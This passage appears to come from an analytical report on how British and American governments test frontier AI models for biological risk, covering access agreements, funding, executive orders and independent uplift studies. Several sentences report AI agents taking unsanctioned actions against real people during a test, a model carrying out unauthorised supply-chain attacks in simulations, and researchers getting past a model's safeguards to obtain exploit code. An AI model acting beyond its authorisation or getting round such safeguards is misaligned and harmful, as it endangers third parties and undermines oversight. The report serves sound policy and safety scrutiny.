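The companies are contributing services, not cash. Their £200 million share probably costs them less than that, since a developer can provide a credit worth £1 to a customer for less than £1. The lab also can't use model credits to pay scientists or rent laboratory space, so it will need the government's £100 million and whatever it can raise from philanthropists for those expenses.

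The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will not start by testing whether Claude or ChatGPT could help an attacker, so the companies are not paying for tests of their own products. UK AISI remains a separate organisation inside government.

The arrangement could still affect independence indirectly. If the lab builds its work around two companies' models, losing access to them would disrupt that work, which would give ministers another reason to avoid a dispute with either company. If the government wanted to publish an unwelcome finding about Claude, it would have to do so while Anthropic was supporting its biosecurity programme. There is no evidence that this has influenced anyone, and the lab is only weeks old. The government could reduce the risk by keeping the lab's staff out of decisions about model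 safety and making sure the lab can switch to another supplier. It plans a scientific advisory committee but has not yet published the details.

The lab may also help the testers. Biologists who use the strongest models every day will learn what those models can and can't do, and would be well placed to notice when a benchmark is out of date.

### The American request of September 2026

The institute's access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations without giving it to UK AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter with the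 prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons.

The explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and gave the reason "because they're American companies".

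That is close to the Bletchley principle that governments should ensure the testing of models developed in their own countries. The official also said that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The institute's earlier access doesn't disprove this, because the Americans may have gone first. But Anthropic had never left the institute out before, so the practice had changed.

If British testers have to wait for American testers to finish, they may have no time to test a model before its launch. In a hypothetical case where a developer finishes a model ten days before launch and the Americans need all ten, the British have none. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to hold these models back from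 the institute too.

The Americans' stated concern was cybersecurity, but a tester without access to the model can't examine its biological capabilities either. Missing Mythos 5.1 was particularly unfortunate because its vetted users include life scientists, and the outside critique of its system card found no independent assessment of its biological capabilities comparable to METR's work on AI research.

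The US government had some reason to be cautious about sharing unreleased models, because any government that tests dangerous models takes on some of the risks of holding them. In 2026 the institute disclosed that, during a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A later post traced an attack to Mythos 5. The institute tightened its security and published a description of the changes. American officials did not publicly cite the incident.

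On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that this restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately commented. The administration restored access after a few weeks of lobbying and could withdraw it again.

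### What remains voluntary

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. It can't make a developer hand over a model, provide an unrestricted version or wait for the tests to finish, and it can't stop a release if the results are bad. Its agreements with the companies make cooperation more predictable, but the September episode showed that a company could leave the institute out without breaking any British law.

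Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later the blogger oliritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a government under Burnham should deliver it. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP suggested that relying on voluntary commitments was not enough, and a minister replied that existing rules already applied to AI at the point of use. Such rules can deal with a harmful chatbot service, but they don't give the institute a model to test before its release. The changes that Narayan planned in October to a cyber security bill would make operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI, but they wouldn't give the institute a model to test before release either.

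The institute can test open-weight models more freely because it can download them without asking. In 2026, it and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, so testing them can't replace early access to closed models.

The institute can also publish criticism of companies it depends on. On 28 September 2026, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. At the end of November it warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute would probably have withheld both findings if keeping its access had been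 its overriding concern.

As of late October 2026, the institute's blog had separate reports on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but the institute had published no such report on a named model's biology capabilities since the joint tests of 2024. The risk of revealing dangerous information probably doesn't fully explain this, since the institute had published overall scores and comparisons with experts before.

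Ministers can ask the institute for information it does not publish, but Parliament has found it harder to get. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July for a meeting with the institute, and complained on 7 September that the request had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

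## How did the United States build its own testing capacity?

The United States set up its testing body in the same month as Britain and had the advantage that most frontier developers were American, but it has spent much less than Britain on the work. In 2026 the US government took a new interest in testing models before release because of concerns about hacking. Biology has had a smaller and less certain place in this effort.

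### From AISI to CAISI

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Executive Order 14110, and put it inside NIST, which writes standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. The institute therefore had to ask developers for their models, as its British counterpart did.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include other frontier developers. The institute still published results from its joint tests with the UK of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by the end of the year. Both sets of tests covered biology.

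In November 2024 the institute also set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and they were to test models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. NIST's AI specialists can run benchmarks, but most people who know what a weapons programme needs work elsewhere in government, often with a security clearance.

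For biology, the Energy Department's national laboratories were probably the most useful members. Some of their scientists have clearances and long experience of biological defence, so they can judge a model's answers against classified information that a company's contractors will never see. The laboratories can also run experiments to test whether a model helps someone do biology work rather than write about it. OpenAI announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2024 to study this question, and Los Alamos has since run a trial. But because some of the information is classified, a government scientist who finds that a model has come close to a secret may not be able to tell the company where. Anthropic is in roughly this position with the government's nuclear tests.

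On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety", but biosecurity remained part of the centre's work. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page uses a newer name because Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce.

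The centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty could conflict with its testing work if it found a serious problem in an American model.

### A small budget

The centre's funding has hardly changed since it opened. Egan and colleagues trace it to the fiscal 2024 budget, which gave NIST up to $10 million for the institute. Congress passed no new budget for 2025 and carried the old amounts forward, which implied another $10 million. In July 2024 the institute also won $10 million from a federal fund for modernising government technology, which agencies usually have to repay within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of that money and paid back 20%, and it was unclear whether the repayments were coming out of the original $10 million. The institute therefore had between $10 million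 and $20 million in fiscal 2025, depending on how one counts the modernisation money, which is in effect a loan.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, November 2026) puts the allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

Egan and colleagues estimate that each employee would cost about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing power. They proposed $59.2 million a year instead, for a staff of 100 that would include ten biology experts. Those ten would cost $3.4 million, a third of what the centre gets now.

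Laboratory trials would be even harder to afford. Two trials a year on the scale of Active Site's would take nearly two-fifths of the centre's budget. The centre can pay for benchmarks and some red-teaming, but someone else will have to fund most of the tests in which people do laboratory work.

### What the Action Plan asked for, and what came out

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI a leading role in testing. CAISI was to work with developers and expert agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. It was also to develop new tests, keep them up to date, and check Chinese models for security flaws and foreign influence.

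CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the plan's warning that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". One of the plan's provisions, which the Center for Health Security has analysed, would help sellers of synthetic DNA share data so that they could spot suspicious patterns across orders to different companies.

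Egan and colleagues thought the plan was a good start but noted that CAISI would need more money for several of its new tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the plan requires, and proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department.

CAISI has published little on biology since then. Its main results on named models still come from the joint tests of 2024. Its later assessments include those of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the latter tested for hacking with UK AISI. It may have tested American models for biological dangers many times without publishing the results, but that doesn't help a legislator who wants to check a system card.

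The closest thing to a new result is a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a research partnership between Scale and the centre that dates from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts compiled its 600 questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them. A legitimate chemist might ask these questions, but they could also serve a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

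The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models did not.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure that by itself, because no novices take part. It gives officials questions that Scale has kept out of the models' training data, which is valuable when the best-known biology benchmarks are saturated. The government chose chemistry, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could build similar tests in any field officials cared about. Officials would still rely on a company, but not on the developer of the model they were testing.

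In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for more funding for the body that tests their products, which suggests that OpenAI benefits from the tests.

### Hacking changes the policy

In its first year back in office, the Trump administration mostly wanted to remove obstacles to AI development. It became more interested in oversight in spring 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. The best known was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company declined to release to the public.

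On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change of approach. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The agreements seem to cover biology, since JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* lists biosecurity among the risks that CAISI would evaluate, which fits the centre's mandate.

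### Executive Order 14409

Trump's next step, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, focused much more narrowly on hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and codebreaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

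A developer can then choose to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

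The order does not mention biology. A model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so the government would probably receive the ones that biosecurity experts most want to see. But the order does not assign anyone to test their biological capabilities during those 30 days.

The order also gives CAISI only a supporting role. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Trump divided responsibility for testing among several national security organisations instead of putting CAISI at the centre. The lead agencies have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST, and BGR notes that the May draft lacked even this requirement. Because CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity and the lead agencies mostly specialise in other things,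 this division makes it easier for biology to become a lower priority.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on developers for money. For biology, the Energy Department's laboratories could do the same job.

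### The restriction on Claude Fable

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, which barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

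Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that less capable models, including some from competitors, could do the same things. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

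Lutnick lifted the restriction on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". When he explained the decision publicly, he referred to the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up with the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

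The episode shows where the government was getting its information, although biology was not the reason for the restriction. Researchers at one technology company raised the alarm after testing another company's product. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic, the company being examined, told the public the result. It wrote that the centre's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which may well have been their view.

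After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered a significant amount of computing power and technical staff to work alongside the government's testers. This is a lot of help for a centre with $10 million a year, and the promise does not exclude biology. However, Anthropic would then be supplying much of what the government needs to test the company's models.

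Early access is also limited because safeguards change after release. On 7 August Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filters, which had been interrupting ordinary questions about health and education. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in tests the system handed about 85% fewer biology conversations to a weaker model. The change was probably sensible, but a government test that finished before the June launch would have covered only the stricter filters.

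### The framework nobody can read

Officials met the 1 August deadline for completing the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. The White House went through it with companies on 4 August but then kept the document private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part would get the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

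According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers state-of-the-art models that have private weights and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the company has to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. These officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which avoids testing a version the public never gets but leaves less time to fix any problems.

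It is unclear whether the framework covers biology. A biological weapon is a national security risk, and Semafor reported an expectation that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way, which would include CAISI's work. But the order behind the framework is about hacking, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. Officials may look at biology during the 30 days, but nothing public requires them to.

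The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but much less reason to hide which kinds of danger it tests for. Trump's order classified the cyber benchmarking but did not require the administration to withhold the rest of the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the decision to withhold it looked odd to outsiders. A smaller developer that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read the framework.

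The framework also leaves out open-weight models, a serious gap for biology. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for these models, as the NTIA had recognised. A voluntary American scheme could hardly make Chinese companies take part, but it could have invited American ones.

### Who is left to interpret the results?

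The Associated Press reports that the administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

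Critics worry that CAISI's findings could be changed or suppressed under political pressure to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. But if the centre doesn't publish its results, nobody outside it can tell whether politics has affected them.

The White House also has fewer people who could interpret biology test results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a syndicated Washington Post article, reports that Biden's White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of his term. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned. Three former officials said that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The staff who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a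 part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

The Post's sources were anonymous, although several had worked for both presidents. A White House official did not answer the paper's questions about staffing, but said the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing." The official also called Biden's policy on DNA screening inadequate, despite the number of people who had worked on it.

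NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives similar figures for the White House pandemic office, which had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. In July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the office. It also brought back Rachel Idowu, an experienced epidemiologist, to the National Security Council. Former officials praised both appointments but said two people were not nearly enough.

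The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* cautions against reading too much into the reorganisation. Presidents have arranged this work in different ways for a century, and the Trump administration moved pandemic planning into the National Security Council, which already handled other biological threats. This is a fair point about structure, but moving the work doesn't replace the people who left, as the Council partly concedes when it calls the reductions a cause for concern.

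Companies have filled some of the gap. OpenAI briefed the administration in 2025 as its models approached the "High" level in biology, and that July it invited more than 50 government experts to its headquarters to discuss using AI for biological defence. The Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, also says the company recently gave a series of briefings to the White House and half a dozen agencies. It is good that officials are asking, but a government with few biosecurity specialists of its own is poorly placed to question what a developer tells it.

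### The case for and against voluntary testing

Voluntary testing gave the government access to companies' models quickly. The institute signed its first two agreements within ten months of opening, and three more companies joined in May 2026. It did not have to wait for Congress, which still had only proposals for compulsory testing before it that summer. A willing company can also offer staff, computing power and advice on how to get the best out of its model, which a legal order might not produce.

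The weakness of a voluntary system is that companies can stop taking part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose by being open. They want officials to have a plan ready for compulsory testing, but don't recommend imposing it yet. Raj Panjabi also thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers that would make the government act before a crisis.

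Governments can withdraw too. Biden's executive order required companies to report biology test results, but that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. Compulsory testing would need an act of Congress to be much more durable than the present agreements.

The American system may also be less voluntary than it was. The Commerce Department took two models off the market three days after their launch, and any company deciding whether to submit its next model will remember that. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the episode might affect companies' compliance. I would guess that it makes them more eager to show officials a model before launch and more careful about what they put in writing.

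## Do independent tests agree with the companies?

Officials who can't test a new model can still compare its system card with what other people have found. Outside results strongly support one of the developers' main claims, that their models know more practical biology than most experts. They also support a second, that this knowledge could help a novice, but much more clearly on written tasks than in a laboratory.

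### Scores against experts

The most independent check comes from the AI Security Institute's private questions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than their average, or about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts averaged 44% and the best model scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

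The institute also tested whether models could help a novice who sends a photograph of lab work, such as a contaminated dish. Until recently, the models' advice had been far worse than a doctoral student's, but in mid-2025 models beat the experts on this test too. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) from start to finish. They could look up the pieces but sometimes joined them in the wrong order.

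SecureBio got a similar result with different questions. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, with OpenAI's separate biology filter switched off. The later version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than any expert who had taken it, though experts often answered only some of the questions. Three biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the models. In one session, a model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study not yet published.

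Models also do well on some longer computing tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that, on tasks that followed well-documented procedures, frontier models consistently matched or beat people with doctorates in biology and at least two years of coding experience.

The developers use several of SecureBio's tests, so a matching score from SecureBio would confirm that a company ran the test properly, but not that the test measures the right thing. The institute's private questions are a better check on whether it does. Since the best models outscored the experts on both sets of questions, the companies' claim about what their models know looks well supported.

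Like the institute's first results in 2024, the report doesn't name the models in its biology charts, so a legislator can't use it to check a system card. The institute also assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds, but the report doesn't include those assessments, which are what an official would want to see.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio names the models it tests. Its public dashboard covers nine companies, more than three years of releases and over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs each test with the same settings for every model, so scores can be compared across companies.

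The dashboard also combines results from several benchmarks into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. The method comes from an index of general AI ability by the research group Epoch AI. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the index shows a clear rise in models' biological ability over successive generations.

Some newer models nevertheless score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more of the questions. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a test correctly but refuses half of it. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the model scores about 40%, and an official could mistake better safeguards for less knowledge. In practice, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

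Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining ones may be easier. On one set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. The model also sometimes declined and offered a safer alternative, but then described something that largely answered the original question. Switching off a company's separate filter is therefore not enough to give outsiders an unrestricted version of the model.

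No index can show whether a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Only experiments with people can do that.

### Novices with and without AI

RAND's red-team study, published in January 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. Its teams planned attacks on paper. Teams using one chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams using another did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the chatbots, and the chatbots' refusals hindered them.

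The result was fair evidence about 2023 models, but they predate the models that outscored experts on the AI Security Institute's biology questions. Newer models can also search databases, run code and interpret photographs, and some later studies have used versions with fewer safeguards.

Four later studies, compared in the table, give a better picture. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a test of whether anyone could measure practical uplift at all. The other three are the institute's study of written protocols, the study of computer-based tasks, and Active Site's laboratory trial. Brackets show 95% ranges.

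| Study | Participants and task | Models | With AI v internet only | Money and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 staff with no laboratory experience; a three-day task, two attempts | ChatGPT o1 | First attempt: 3 of 5 v 1 of 5. After two: 4 of 5 v 3 of 5 | Los Alamos research fund; OpenAI supplied the model |
| AI Security Institute | Non-experts writing a virus-recovery protocol; number not given | Unnamed frontier models | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times higher (2.8–7.9) | UK government |
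| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices; eight sets of computer-based tasks, up to 13 hours for the longest | Mainly mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | About 17% v 5% correct; odds 4.16 times higher (2.63–6.87) | Scale AI and SecureBio ran it; no outside funder named; safeguards on |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; 39 four-hour laboratory sessions | Mid-2025 models from the same three developers | 5.2% v 6.6% finished the core tasks; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation; safety filters off |

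The institute's 4.7 and the computer study's 4.16 are odds ratios. They compare the two groups' odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, or 1.6 times as high. The AI users would be almost five times as likely to succeed only if feasible protocols were very rare without AI. The institute did not publish the two success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much likelier they were to succeed.

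The computer study does give both rates. Its AI users were about three and a half times as accurate as the controls, which is still a big effect.

#### The Los Alamos pilot

Participants had to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. The large gap on the first attempt is weak evidence because each group had only five people. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still have appeared about a quarter of the time. Laboratory staff gave brief help to anyone who got stuck, so the second attempts were not entirely the participants' own work. When the team tested the samples for the intended product, three from the AI group and two from the control group contained it.

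Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift. They recommend watching how people go wrong rather than concentrating on statistical significance. They observed, for example, that in early runs a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling participants to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. OpenAI's text-based model solved that problem, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

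#### The computer study

Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it scored 5%, and experts scored 22%. On SecureBio's pathogen test, the scores were 41%, 10% and 31%. The comparison between the two groups of novices is more reliable than the comparison with experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices may have had longer.

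The exception was a long virology task, on which controls scored 58% and AI users 53%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for a chatbot to find. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret. Still, it fits the idea that a chatbot helps most when the hard part is finding the right information.

The study's most alarming finding is that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having had difficulty getting past safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* concludes that safeguards barely hinder misuse, which seems too strong. The number comes largely from an automated reading of what participants wrote, and people who don't mention a problem may still have had one. The Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard would have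 little reason to block most of its questions. The finding is worrying for the more dangerous tasks, but it doesn't show how easily someone could get help with an actual weapon.

#### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science. They were novices at laboratory work, but many would have understood a textbook better than a random member of the public.

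AI had some benefits that the final success rates don't show. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of AI users and 63% of controls succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. That result needs some caution, because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave, and the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

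The trial surprised people outside the companies. Beforehand, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Both estimates were too high, and the expected advantage for AI did not appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. Respondents also judged that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

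The Frontier Model Forum provided industry funding for the trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. A developer worried about regulation might welcome a finding of little uplift. But the team used blinded assessors and registered its main measure before the trial began. These safeguards make it hard for a funder to influence the outcome, though a funder could more easily influence the choice of question.

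The AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies, and its brief account of them sounds more worrying. It reports that novices with a chatbot can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the chatbot more were more likely to succeed. However, it gives no success rates and no results for a control group. Keen participants may also have both used the chatbot more and worked harder. In Active Site's trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at cell culture, although the result was too uncertain to rule out a link. The institute said it hoped to publish more, but until it does, its laboratory findings can't count for much against a trial with published numbers.

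### Why does AI help more on paper?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says the evidence suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is probably right, but the size of the difference is uncertain. If novices start at 5% accuracy, the computer study's range of odds ratios means AI made them 2.4 to 5.3 times as accurate. For a typical laboratory task, the pooled estimate from Active Site's trial ranges from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The two ranges barely overlap, but the true effects could be closer than the headline numbers suggest.

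The gap is probably due mainly to the task rather than the age of the models, because both studies used roughly the same generation. In a written test, a participant can copy the chatbot's answer, and about 80% of the AI users in the computer study got direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, participants have to carry out the advice by hand, notice when the cells look unhealthy and work out which of a dozen steps went wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the controls became more convinced that it would have helped.

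The models' bad advice, which Rodriguez and colleagues documented, also explains part of the gap. It mattered even when participants were choosing pieces of DNA from a list, which takes no laboratory skill. The trial counted 56 of the AI users as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Newer models may already have narrowed this part of the gap.

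In the computer study, which covered a similar subject, AI users scored 78% on a task that involved designing DNA fragments, against 17% for the controls. Those participants could program, and most worked on only one task. Active Site's participants had several difficult jobs to do at once, and 40% of the AI users never sent a chatbot a photograph.

In the computer study, models working alone usually beat the novices who were using them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. A determined attacker with months to practise might close much of that gap. METR therefore warns that trials like Active Site's may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, though it adds that nobody yet knows whether they underestimate or overestimate it.

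A short trial may miss uplift if most participants run out of time before it appears, but it can also exaggerate AI's importance if AI mainly makes people faster. At Los Alamos, the AI group's lead shrank from two people to one after a second attempt. An attacker who isn't in a hurry would care more about being able to finish than about saving six days.

The laboratory results are so imprecise because the samples were small, but that doesn't account for the low estimates. A larger repeat of Active Site's trial with the same models would give a more precise estimate, which could be higher or lower. A repeat with 2026 models would instead measure the effect of those models, which would be more useful to know.

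A small uplift can also be a worrying result. More than half of the trial's internet group succeeded at cell culture, which many biologists had expected to require skills learned from a teacher. If novices can manage without AI, a chatbot has less to add, but the task is also a weaker barrier than people had assumed. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Against this, few people finished all the core tasks, and some of the work proved very hard for nearly everyone.

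### When models suspect a test

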